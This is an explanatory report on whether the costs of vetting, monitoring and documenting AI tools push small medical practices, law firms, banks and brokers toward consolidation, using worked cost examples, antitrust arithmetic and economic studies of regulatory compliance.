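# Do AI compliance costs push finance, law and medicine toward consolidation?

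## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Firms in finance, law and medicine use artificial intelligence (AI) to take notes, search documents, flag suspicious payments and draft advice. The professionals remain answerable for the results, so lawmakers, regulators, insurers and clients increasingly expect firms to check their AI tools and keep records of the checks. A firm's compliance cost is the money and staff time it spends meeting these requirements. Much of that cost may be nearly the same for a firm of two people as for a firm of two hundred, and if so, it could push small firms to sell, merge or close. Nobody has yet measured the whole sequence for AI, from a new rule to a firm's sale, merger or closure, but researchers can study its parts separately using terms and methods from law and economics.

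### One tool, two buyers

Suppose a family practice with two doctors and a hospital group with several hundred, both in California, each want an AI scribe, software that records the conversation in the exam room and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign. The vendor (the company that sells the tool) offers both the same product.

The practice must complete some paperwork before the first recording. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which contains the main federal rules on health privacy, requires the practice to have a written contract with any vendor that handles patient information on its behalf. HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists ten things this contract must do, such as bind the vendor's subcontractors to the same restrictions and, where feasible, require the vendor to return or destroy patient data when the contract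 ends. HHS publishes sample wording but warns that copying it does not replace consulting a lawyer. The practice also needs a written analysis of the risks to its electronic records, and HHS expects organizations to reassess those risks when they plan to bring in new technology.

Once the scribe is running, doctors have extra work at every visit. The *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (CTRC, 2026), which a telehealth support center wrote for California physicians, says the doctor must get explicit consent before each recording and note it in the chart. The doctor also has to read the draft closely, because clinicians are responsible for mistakes in a note whether or not AI wrote it (Brady, 2026, *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*). Beyond this, the practice largely decides how closely to check the notes. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) argues that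 small practices typically lack the capacity for a formal evaluation and suggests a lighter check. For about one note in twenty, the doctor writes a brief version before looking at the AI's draft, then compares the two. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day would write one extra note a day.

The legal minimum is nearly the same for the hospital group as for the two-doctor practice, since both need the contract, the risk analysis and consent at every visit. But a hospital also faces the expectations in the Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, wrote this guidance in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance that includes clinicians and industry. Under the guidance, a healthcare organization should have a formal governance structure for AI, a designated person with technical expertise, and regular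 reports to its board. It should also ask how the vendor tested the tool and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles the organization's own patients. The guidance is voluntary and addresses organizations of all sizes, but accredited hospitals have the most reason to follow it. Large groups also have to satisfy people whom a two-doctor practice does not employ. The health system in *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* agreed with its unions on an 11-week pilot before discussing broader use by its advanced practice providers (nurse practitioners and similar staff), and an internal oversight committee had to approve the expansion.

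*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work a hospital group may put into introducing an AI scribe. The first phase at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital group, involved only twenty clinicians in 2024. For them, UW Health set up several workgroups, connected the scribe to its records system and built a live dashboard. Professional coders also spent 598 hours checking whether the diagnoses in the notes supported the diagnosis codes for the visits. They found that the accuracy of the diagnosis coding had fallen from 79 percent to 35 percent, because of a note template that staff had simplified to suit the scribe and not because of the AI itself. A redesigned template and more training brought accuracy back to 80 percent. A two-doctor practice that made the same change might well have learned of the problem from rejected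 insurance claims.

The hospital group does far more work in total than the practice. The comparison per doctor is much less clear, and it is the cost per doctor that affects whether a small practice can stay in business.

### Vetting, monitoring and documenting

The two buyers' tasks fall under three headings. *Vetting* is the work a firm does before it relies on a tool: finding out what data the tool takes in and where the data go, reading the vendor's evidence, negotiating the contract, and deciding who may use the tool for what. It can include local validation, which means testing the tool on the firm's own cases or patients. Harrop (2026), writing for the Medical Group Management Association, proposes that medical practices at least describe the use briefly, map the data flow, plan a pilot, and name someone to monitor the tool afterwards. Harrop would ask for the same when a vendor adds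 a major AI feature to software the practice already uses. Vendors add such features often, so vetting is seldom finished.

*Monitoring* means checking a tool in use, both by correcting individual outputs, such as a draft note, and by checking the tool's overall performance, especially after the vendor updates the model. Correcting drafts is a variable cost, which grows with the number of professionals, clients or pieces of work. A performance dashboard is closer to a fixed cost, which does not grow with the number of professionals or clients. Guidance differs on how much monitoring is enough. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often, and tools that only help with documentation "periodically". The American Medical Association (AMA) advises doctors in *Governance for AI* to monitor all AI tools, whatever their risk. A practice could satisfy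 both by monitoring every tool but some only rarely, though a small office that followed the AMA's advice in full would have much more work.

*Documenting* means keeping records of vetting, monitoring, consent and disclosure, and of whatever the tool produces. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) that a single transcription workflow can produce audio, transcripts, summaries, draft notes and system logs, each with its own privacy, retention and disclosure risks. Deciding how long to keep each of them is about as hard for a practice of two doctors as for one of two hundred.

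A firm's AI governance means the arrangements it makes for all this. In a small firm, these may amount to a two-page policy and one responsible partner.

### Who can demand the work

Legislators have so far imposed fewer AI requirements than the volume of commentary suggests. Since August 1, 2026, Louisiana has required a verbal disclosure to the patient before any AI-transcribed recording of a visit. The law does not require the patient's permission, according to *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that only a small number of states have laws that specifically require disclosure of AI transcription tools, though older laws on recording and privacy apply everywhere.

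Supervisors are agencies that can inspect a firm and see its files. They matter most in finance, where bank examiners visit routinely, and least in law. Courts act after the event. They sanction lawyers who file briefs with invented citations, and they decide what counts as a record. In an early ruling, a Washington judge held that patients have no right to the audio from an AI scribe, likening it to handwritten notes, as the AMA reported in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. Courts have given little guidance on the more expensive question of malpractice, since Brady found no public case that involved an AI scribe.

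Professional bodies include bar associations, medical boards and accreditors such as the Joint Commission. Their guidance is often formally voluntary, but a plaintiff's lawyer can cite it as the standard a careful firm would have met. Insurers have a similar indirect influence. *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from the malpractice insurer TMLT, gives practices sample wording for telling patients about AI. Clients can also refuse the use of AI. A corporation can forbid its outside lawyers to use it on the corporation's matters, and a patient can decline to be recorded, as some did at UW Health on privacy grounds even after their clinicians explained the safeguards.

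Compliance demands come from many sources and do not form a clear standard. According to the commentary *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), it remains unclear in US medicine who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong. This uncertainty probably costs a small firm more than a large one, because the large firm already employs someone to resolve it.

### Which firms are meant

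In finance, the question concerns banks, which take deposits and make loans; brokers, which buy and sell securities for customers; and financial advisers, who charge for investment advice and often work in firms of a few people. In law, it concerns law firms, from solo practitioners to partnerships of several thousand lawyers, but not companies' in-house legal departments. In medicine, it concerns medical practices and the hospitals and health systems that increasingly employ doctors.

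An independent is a firm that belongs to the professionals who work in it and is not part of a larger group. The term fits a two-doctor practice or a small law firm well but fits banks poorly, because bankers rarely own their bank. The nearest equivalent in banking is a community bank outside any larger group.

### Consolidation and concentration

Consolidation is the movement of professionals and clients into fewer, larger firms. It happens most visibly through mergers and purchases, but also through hiring and closure, as when a solo lawyer joins a large firm or a retiring doctor's patients move to the hospital's clinic. In most US states only lawyers may own a law firm, so outside investors cannot buy one outright, and consolidation in law depends more on hiring and closure.

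Market concentration is a different thing: how much of a given market its largest firms hold. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in the market. It runs from near 0, for a market with a great many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Four equal firms have 25 percent each, which gives

25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500.

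If two of them merge, the market has one firm with 50 percent and two with 25 percent:

50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750.

A merger raises the index by twice the product of the merging firms' market shares, here 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies presume that a merger harms competition when it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100.

Small purchases can fall below that threshold. If a hospital group with 30 percent of a local market buys a practice with 1 percent, the index rises by only 60 points. If the group buys ten such practices one after another, each purchase adds between 60 and 78 points, for a total of 690. The index may not change at all when a national group buys its first practice in a town. A profession may therefore lose most of its independents while local concentration hardly changes, so the two need separate evidence.

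### How researchers separate a rule from everything else

Independents disappear for many reasons, so a fall in their number after a new rule is weak evidence that the rule caused it. Economists look for a compliance shock, a new rule that raises compliance costs at a known date, and use a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in firms the rule covers with the change over the same period in similar firms it does not cover.

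In an invented example, one state orders every medical practice that uses AI to commission a yearly audit, and its neighbor does not. Over the next two years, the number of independent practices falls from 1,000 to 880 in the first state, or 12 percent, and from 800 to 744 in the neighboring state, or 7 percent. The estimated effect of the audit rule is the difference between the two declines, 5 percentage points. This estimate assumes that without the rule both states would have seen the same percentage decline. If a hospital group happened to buy many practices in the first state during the same period, researchers would wrongly count those purchases as an effect of the audits. Researchers usually check whether the number of practices changed at similar rates in both states in earlier years, which helps but cannot rule out a coincidence.

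The method also needs enough firms. UW Health used a version of it to watch for faults in its scribe rollout. Around the time of the template error, the estimates were in the direction expected from a fault, with clinicians using the scribe less and spending more time on notes. But there were so few clinicians that every confidence interval included zero, and it was a manual review of 797 visits that revealed the fault.

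AI rules so far make poor compliance shocks. Much of the pressure comes from voluntary guidance that has no starting date and does not clearly define which firms it covers. Louisiana's disclosure rule has an exact date, but it requires little more than a sentence at the start of a visit, which is unlikely to force any practice to close. This is the main reason this report must rely so much on evidence from earlier, heavier regulation.

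### The chain from rule to oversight

The claim that AI compliance costs consolidate the professions has five links, and the chain can break at each of them.

1. **A rule creates work.** A demand from a court, insurer or client can do the same. But rules slip: the EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) records that HHS had planned to finish a revision of the HIPAA security rule by May 2026 and now aims for July 2027. Firms also ignore what nobody enforces. In a January 2026 poll of 328 medical group leaders that Harrop reports, 56 percent had neither AI governance nor a formal AI policy and were not developing one.

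2. **The work has a fixed part.** If nearly all of it were consent and correction at each visit, small firms would have no handicap. Physicians Practice's *8 ways to get your practice's AI house in order before 2027* (2026) offers some comfort here, with the argument that most of the work is policy and paperwork and needs no technology budget. Paperwork still takes hours, however, and a policy takes about as long to write for two doctors as for fifty.

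3. **The fixed part weighs more on small firms.** This is simple arithmetic if both firms do the same work, but they may not. HHS accepts that the method of a risk analysis will vary with an organization's size and capabilities, and the hospital group in the example takes on committees and pilots that the practice never needs.

4. **Some small firms leave or sell.** Others may raise their fees, share the cost with other firms, leave the checking to the vendor or do without the tool. Owners also sell because they want to retire or because a buyer offers a good price, and firms in all three professions were merging well before AI arrived.

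5. **The market left behind is easier or harder to oversee.** A supervisor can inspect ten large firms more thoroughly than a thousand small ones, and a large firm can afford the kind of checking that found the fault at UW Health. On the other hand, a mistake in a large firm's AI tool reaches more clients before anyone notices. If the surviving firms all use the same tool, they may also make the same mistake at once, a problem known as correlated errors. Independents that all buy from one vendor would have that problem too, so the number of firms may matter less here than the number of tools.

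## How a fixed cost favours larger firms

The two-doctor practice and the hospital group both needed a contract and a risk analysis before they could use an AI scribe. A simple formula shows how much such shared tasks cost per professional. Suppose a firm has N professionals and uses n AI tools. It spends F dollars a year on its governance program, V dollars a year on reviewing each tool, and c dollars a year on each user, for things like training. The yearly compliance cost per professional is

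(F + nV)/N + c.

F and nV are fixed costs, so a larger firm pays less of them per professional. As an illustration, let F be $30,000, n be 3, V be $10,000 and c be $500, which makes the fixed cost $60,000 a year. The last column of the table assumes that each professional brings in $500,000 a year.

| Professionals | Fixed cost per professional | Total cost per professional | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
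| 1 | $60,000 | $60,500 | 12.1% |
| 10 | $6,000 | $6,500 | 1.3% |
| 100 | $600 | $1,100 | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | $60 | $560 | 0.11% |

A firm gets most of the advantage of size while it is still small. Growing from one professional to ten saves $54,000 per professional, but growing from 100 to 1,000 saves only $540. On these figures, AI compliance costs could put heavy pressure on solo professionals, but a firm of 100 would save little by growing.

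The weakest assumption is that every firm runs the same program. If a firm of 1,000 spends $1 million on governance and reviews thirty tools, its cost is $1,800 per professional. If a solo professional spends $2,000 on a short policy and $1,000 on reviewing a single tool, the cost is $3,500. The solo professional pays about twice as much, but an extra $1,700 a year would not force many people to sell. The pressure to consolidate therefore depends largely on whether regulators, insurers and clients accept a lighter program from a small firm.

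Companies that build AI systems face much larger costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of a system's total cost, and could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. A professional firm that buys its tools avoids most of this work, though vendors may pass on some of the cost.

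### What two small firms save by merging

Two ten-person firms that use the same three tools each pay $65,000 a year, or $130,000 together. If they merge, they need only one governance program and three reviews, and their combined bill falls to $70,000. This saves $60,000 a year, or $3,000 per professional, which is 0.6 percent of revenue. The saving halves if the firms use different tools and the merged firm keeps all six.

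The deal could easily cost more than a year's saving. The owners must pay lawyers and accountants, move client records into one system and accept that some clients will leave. In law, a merged firm may have to drop a client whose opponent the other firm represents. If all this costs $200,000, the owners need more than three years to recover it. They also give up some control over their hours, clients and choice of colleagues, which many owners would pay more than $3,000 a year to keep. For firms of this size, AI compliance is a weak reason to merge, though it might persuade an owner who was already considering it. Two solo professionals would have a much stronger reason, since they would save $30,000 each, but they also have cheaper options than a merger.

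### Five responses to the cost

A small firm can absorb the cost out of its income. If half of revenue is left as income after other expenses, $6,500 takes 2.6 percent of a professional's income in the ten-person firm, and $60,500 takes 24 percent of a solo practitioner's. Raising fees may not help much, because the largest firms' costs have risen by only $560 per professional, which gives them little reason to charge more. Competitors can usually pass some of a cost on to clients when it rises equally for all of them.

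A small firm can also buy compliance from a consultant, who can review a tool once and sell the result to fifty firms, spreading the cost much as a large firm does. However, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI rules often burden smaller firms disproportionately because they must either hire costly consultants or spend time building the skills from scratch. The consultant's price will depend on how much of the work is the same for each client.

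A firm can avoid the compliance cost by not using AI, but it then loses the benefit. Suppose AI saves each professional time worth $10,000 a year. A firm comes out ahead if its compliance cost per professional is below $10,000, which on the figures above requires at least seven professionals. Smaller firms do better without the tools. However, the benefit may be larger for small firms. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, suggests that ready-made AI tools may lower fixed costs and the size a firm needs to compete, if access to the tools is broad and affordable.

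Some firms will use AI without the controls, which costs nothing until something goes wrong. The January 2026 poll of medical group leaders suggests that this is common.

Finally, the owner can sell. A buyer with 1,000 professionals already has a governance program, so adding one more person costs it $500 a year, while the same person working alone would spend $60,500. Buyer and seller can split the $60,000 a year saved, so a practice can be worth more to a large firm than to its owner. But the saving is that large only if the owner would otherwise have spent the money. If the owner would have done without AI, the gain from joining the large firm is the tool's benefit minus the cost per user, or $9,500 a year.

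### Duties a firm can avoid

The third response, doing without AI, is available only when a rule applies just to firms that use it. If a rule imposed the $60,500 on every firm in the profession, a solo professional would have to pay, break the rule or leave. A solo who can avoid the cost by refusing the tool is still at a disadvantage of $9,440, because a rival in the 1,000-person firm gains $10,000 from AI and pays $560 for compliance. That is much less than $60,000, and the disadvantage can never exceed the value of the tool.

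That limit rises as the tools improve. If AI were worth $50,000 a year to each professional, the solo practitioner would still lose money by adopting it with full controls, but would fall $49,440 a year behind the rival by refusing it. Refusing also becomes harder when vendors build AI into software a firm already uses, or when clients come to expect the speed AI allows.

Many of the earlier rules that economists have studied applied to every firm above a certain size in a line of business. Their effects on small firms probably overstate what AI duties would do now, because firms can still avoid those duties by working without AI. This difference should shrink as working without AI becomes less practical.

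### Who pays most in practice

Under the formula, the smallest firm always pays the most per professional. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* expresses a similar view, common in policy debates, that compliance "imposes a bigger burden on small firms than on large firms". *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) found a more complicated pattern in American firms' compliance spending between 2002 and 2014.

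The economists combined two government datasets. A Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 1.2 million workplaces records how many people work in each occupation and what they earn. A second database, O*NET, lists the tasks in each occupation, with 19,636 tasks in total. They searched these tasks for words such as "regulation" and "statutes" and removed false matches by hand, which left 829 tasks related to regulation. From these they estimated the share of working time that each occupation spends on compliance, which is 34.3 percent for compliance officers and zero for about two-thirds of occupations. Weighting these shares by wages gives the percentage of a firm's wage bill that goes to compliance.

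In an invented example, a firm employs one compliance officer at $80,000 and nineteen people at $60,000 whose jobs involve no compliance tasks. The measure counts 34.3 percent of the officer's pay, or $27,440, as compliance spending, which is 2.2 percent of the firm's $1,220,000 wage bill. The real average was 1.34 percent on the strictest definition and 3.33 percent on a broad one that includes tax compliance. The measure also picks up changes in regulation. After Congress tightened credit card rules in 2009, the share rose sharply at card issuers and stayed flat at similar lenders.

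The share of wages that firms spent on compliance rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. At firms of about 500 employees, the share was on average 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. The pattern held within the same industry and state, within individual firms over time, and in finance. The data end in 2014, but the burden does not seem to have eased since. *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, an OECD working paper that uses a similar measure, puts the US share at 4.0 percent in 2012 and 4.2 percent in 2024.

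Trebbi and colleagues tested three possible causes. The first was fixed costs, which would explain why the share falls beyond 500 employees. Larger firms did hand more of the work to specialists such as compliance officers, who accounted for almost three times as large a part of compliance spending at firms of 5,000 employees as at firms of 50. The second was lighter rules for small firms, which would explain why the share rises up to 500 employees. The third was uneven enforcement, as small firms might spend less because inspectors rarely visit them.

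Their model shows why enforcement could matter. A firm chooses an amount R of compliance labor, which costs w per unit. An inspector arrives with probability p, and the fine equals the amount the rules require, Q, divided by the amount the firm has done. The firm therefore minimizes

wR + pQ/R,

and the best choice is R = √(pQ/w). If a small firm's chance of inspection is a quarter of its larger rival's and everything else is equal, it does half as much compliance. Lighter rules lower Q, rarer inspections lower p, and from outside the result looks the same.

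To separate the effect of rules from that of enforcement, the economists used the fact that agencies change their rules and their staffing at different times. For twelve federal agencies, they measured changes in the rules by the compliance hours each agency reported to the White House, and changes in enforcement by the size of its regulatory staff. They then sorted compliance tasks by which kind of change firms responded to. The gap in compliance spending between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees was 0.57 percent of the wage bill, and tasks tied to rule changes accounted for 0.55 percentage points of it. Spending on tasks tied to enforcement hardly varied with firm size. The economists concluded that fixed costs and lighter rules produce the pattern and that uneven enforcement plays little part. This is persuasive but not conclusive, because owners who never expect an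 inspector, however many the agency employs, might ignore new rules just as exempt firms do.

Most independent firms in finance, law and medicine have far fewer than 500 employees. In that range the compliance share rises with size, the opposite of what the formula predicts. But the formula assumes that every firm has the same duties, and small firms paid less mostly because lawmakers had exempted them from some duties. An AI rule with no size exemption would not protect them in this way.

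The study also leaves out some costs that matter here. It excludes law and accounting firms because they sell compliance work. It does not count compliance work that firms buy from outsiders, which industry surveys put at 2.8 percent of compliance costs in the securities business and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. Firms with no in-house specialist may well buy more. It does not separately capture the one-time cost of learning a new rule, and a wage survey may miss the evenings an owner spends on paperwork. It also cannot show what compliance would have cost firms that had already closed.

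*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) used different data and came closer to the conventional view. It drew on regulators' own estimates of the cost of major federal rules between 1970 and 2018, mostly on subjects such as the environment and workplace safety. The average cost was $9,093 per employee at small firms and $5,246 at large ones, although small firms had faced lower costs than large ones until the early 2000s. When the cost of regulation in an industry doubled, employment fell by 1.5 percent at small firms and rose by 1.4 percent at large ones, comparing firms within the same state and industry. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration, which makes it more likely that the adopted rules caused the shift toward large firms.

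Both studies may be right. Singla used estimates of what compliance would require, including machinery, while Trebbi and colleagues measured the wages that firms actually paid. If a small firm ignores a rule, the cost of complying still counts in Singla's figure but not in the wage measure. AI compliance is mostly staff time, so the wage measure is probably the better guide to its cost. Singla's employment results are more relevant to consolidation, but the effect was modest, with even a doubling of costs moving employment by less than 2 percent. Large firms can also gain more than a cost advantage. Collier reports in *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too* that when firms adopted technology to comply with a 2014 rule on broker-dealers, it mostly benefited the large ones.

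### Why a large firm might welcome a costly rule

Some economists argue that large firms help to bring about the regulation that imposes these costs. Singla traces the idea to George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries lobby for regulation to keep competitors out and raise their own profits. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when raising rivals' costs is profitable. A firm that tries to ruin its rivals by cutting prices loses money from the start and may never earn it back. A firm that raises its rivals' costs need not take that loss, and it can gain even if every rival survives, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price goes up. Salop and Scheffman list product standards and other government regulations among the means, and note that a mandatory standard may cost the large firm almost nothing.

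The strategy is profitable if, at the same output, it raises the price the large firm can charge by more than it raises that firm's average cost. In the earlier example, suppose that a rule makes all firms adopt the full AI program and that higher fees then bring in an extra $1,000 a year per professional. The firm of 1,000 spends $560 per professional and has a net gain of $440, while the firm of ten spends $6,500 and has a net loss of $5,500. The large firm is better off with the rule, even though the rule costs it $560,000 a year.

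Salop and Scheffman's model is difficult to apply to AI governance. *Raising rivals fixed costs* points out that the model concerns variable costs, which make each extra client more expensive to serve, so small firms immediately take on less work or charge more. A fixed cost does not change the cost of serving the next client, so fees rise only if some small firms leave the market or others decide not to enter it. A small firm that can escape an AI duty by giving up the tool has less reason to leave. Large law firms and hospital groups therefore stand to gain less from AI duties than from a rule that nobody could avoid.

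Some evidence suggests that large firms in other industries do behave this way. Macedoni and Weinberger examined more than 20,000 lobbying reports by US firms. They classified a sample by hand, according to whether the firm supported or opposed stricter rules, and trained an algorithm to sort the rest with 86 to 87 percent accuracy. Firms at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive rules than firms at the 25th, holding capital constant. The relationship was stronger in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mainly fixed, as the theory predicts. They cite the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, which Philip Morris supported and smaller cigarette makers opposed. Large firms might also support rules to shape them, signal quality or improve their reputation, but the effect of size remained after accounting for these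 motives.

Singla studied firms' comments on proposed federal rules and found that large firms oppose regulation in general but push for the rules that hurt small firms. This is compatible with Macedoni and Weinberger's result, since large firms can oppose most rules and still support more of them than small firms do.

Neither study looks specifically at AI rules for professional firms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the argument to AI, but it discusses technology companies rather than professional firms. It argues that these companies promote standards that mirror their own internal practices because competitors with fewer resources will struggle to meet them. If such standards became law, small vendors would suffer first, and small professional firms would be affected mainly through higher prices and a narrower choice of tools.

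Researchers could look for the same motive in the professions by comparing what large and small firms say about the same AI proposal. If the argument is right, large hospital groups should support mandatory governance committees, which are a fixed cost, and resist requirements that cost money at every visit, such as a new consent form. They should also oppose exemptions for small practices. Support for a rule would not be enough to show the motive, because a large firm that already meets a standard may just want the same rule in every state. Opposition to an exemption would be stronger evidence, although a hospital group could sincerely believe that patients of small practices need the same protection. The theory also predicts that, after such a rule takes effect, some small practices will close and the remaining firms will raise their fees by more than their own compliance costs.

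## What AI rules demand of banks, brokers and financial advisers

Banks checked mathematical models long before they used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code), and their supervisors have written detailed advice on how to do it. Finance is therefore a good place to see which AI compliance costs are fixed and which grow with the business.

### One credit-scoring model, step by step

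A bank might use a model to estimate how likely each applicant for a car loan is to default. Model risk management is the work of finding out where such a model can go wrong and limiting the harm. The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies set out good practice for this work in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. The entry for the credit model might give its purpose, owner, input data and known limits.

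The bank then validates the model, normally before first using it. The agencies look for "effective challenge", meaning review by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. The analyst who built the model should not approve it, so a bank with only one analyst may have to pay an outsider to review it. The validator checks the design, including whether the loans used to develop the model resemble the bank's own, and compares the model's predictions with results. If the model predicted that 3 percent of a group would default and 5 percent did, the bank may need to adjust it.

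Monitoring repeats that comparison while the model is in use, because borrowers and the economy change. Documentation records the design choices, tests and exceptions so a new employee or an examiner can follow them.

These steps take about as long for a thousand applicants as for a hundred thousand. Other work grows with the number of applicants. Under federal fair-lending rules, a lender must generally give rejected applicants the specific reasons and keep records of consumer applications for 25 months. Staff may also review cases in which a loan officer overrode the score. The table uses invented figures for the hours two banks spend in a year.

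| Work | Grows with | 1,000 applications | 100,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Models | 10 | 10 |
| Validation | Models | 300 | 300 |
| Monitoring reports | Models | 100 | 100 |
| Documentation | Models | 90 | 90 |
| Individual decisions | Applications | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total hours | | 600 | 10,500 |
| Minutes per application | | 36 | 6.3 |

A large bank would probably do the first four steps more thoroughly. If it spent ten times as long on them, its total would rise to 15,000 hours, or 9 minutes per application, which is still a quarter of the small bank's figure.

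The small bank also gets weaker evidence for its money. Suppose it approves 500 loans and the model correctly puts each loan's chance of default at 2 percent. The bank should expect 10 defaults, but could easily see from 4 to 16 by chance, so it can learn little about the model from a year of results. The large bank, with 50,000 loans, should expect between about 940 and 1,060 defaults, so it would notice a much smaller error in the model's estimate.

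A bank that buys a model from a vendor saves the cost of building it but not of checking it. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code and data, but they still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand how the model works, have someone validate it, and keep comparing its output with actual results.

### The change of April 17, 2026

Banks had worked from guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote in 2011. On April 17, 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, replaced it. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

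The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Fewer than 100 of the more than 4,000 US banks are that large. A smaller bank may still need it if it has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. The FDIC had previously set its threshold at $1 billion.

The guidance is also weaker than what banks were used to. The agencies will not criticize a bank for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to a 2025 bulletin in which the agency told community banks they did not have to validate their models every year.

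Finally, the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions, such as starting a payment, with little human direction). It still covers the credit model above, even if that model uses ordinary machine learning, but not a chatbot that drafts the loan officer's memo. The agencies let banks choose suitable controls for generative and agentic tools.

Bankers disagree about whether that omission helps them. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed it in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) and said it would particularly help community banks. His support is only weak evidence against the theory that large firms favor rules their small rivals cannot afford, because the association represents banks of every size and could hardly have opposed relief for its smaller members.

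*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, takes a more worried view. It argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors generative AI, but the bank will now have no standard to point to. A large bank can assign a team to write its own standard, while a small bank may have to guess what its examiner will accept.

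### What examiners have asked since

In April the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on how banks use AI, this time including generative and agentic tools. The request would create no duties for banks. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described it as planned on July 9.

According to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks during routine examinations to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about vendors, client data and whether the bank could shut a system down. One source said that AI came up in every examination. By October, regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control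 increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

On November 4, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for the systems that the April guidance had left out. Following an executive order, the agency now calls these systems "super intelligence", but the term covers everything US law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots. The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, testing, vendor risk and internal audit. Examiners are to focus more on what would happen if a system failed than on how advanced it is, so a simple program that can start transactions may deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

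The OCC framework is for examiners and creates no requirements for banks, but banks typically comply closely with such guidance (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026). Based on a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank might document what a system is for, who is allowed to use it, which data it can access and when a person must step in before deploying the system, then reassess it after each material change. This is again mostly a cost per tool, although examiners should adjust their expectations to the bank's size and the risks of its AI.

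State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks and are the main supervisors of many small ones. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the agencies' umbrella group in September published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use for AI. Since many of the largest banks have national charters, the state playbook probably matters to more small banks than the OCC's framework does.

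AI compliance may take community banks little work for now. They are only beginning to use generative AI, for tasks such as summarizing emails and drafting documents, according to Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*. Examiners who follow the OCC's approach would not treat such uses as a high priority.

### Vendors and the small bank

Small banks rarely build AI, so much of their compliance work is checking vendors. The agencies' 2023 guidance on vendor relationships applies to banks of every size. On September 11, 2026, they proposed a replacement meant to be less prescriptive. Comments are open until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The Federal Reserve is consulting separately on a guide for the community banks it supervises. Both the proposal and the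 2023 guidance are non-binding.

Core providers, which run the software for a bank's accounts and loans, are often the hardest vendors for a bank to check. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, according to regulators, these companies sometimes give banks little information and can disrupt their efforts to check them. A large bank can threaten to switch providers, but a small bank that asks how an AI feature works may get no useful answer, and moving all its accounts would cost far more than the feature is worth. Lighter guidance would reduce the small bank's paperwork but not increase its bargaining power.

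### Brokers and investment advisers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US brokers and the larger investment advisers. FINRA, an industry body that the SEC oversees, supervises brokers directly. Neither has an equivalent of SR 26-2. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), FINRA told brokers that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds a tool or buys it.

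The most important of these is Rule 3110, which requires a broker to supervise its staff and have written procedures for doing so. If the broker uses AI for supervision, for example to screen employees' emails, FINRA expects the procedures to address data protection and the model's accuracy. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggested that firms consider keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model they used and when, and having people review the results. Software can keep the logs cheaply, but someone has to choose the settings and decide which results to review.

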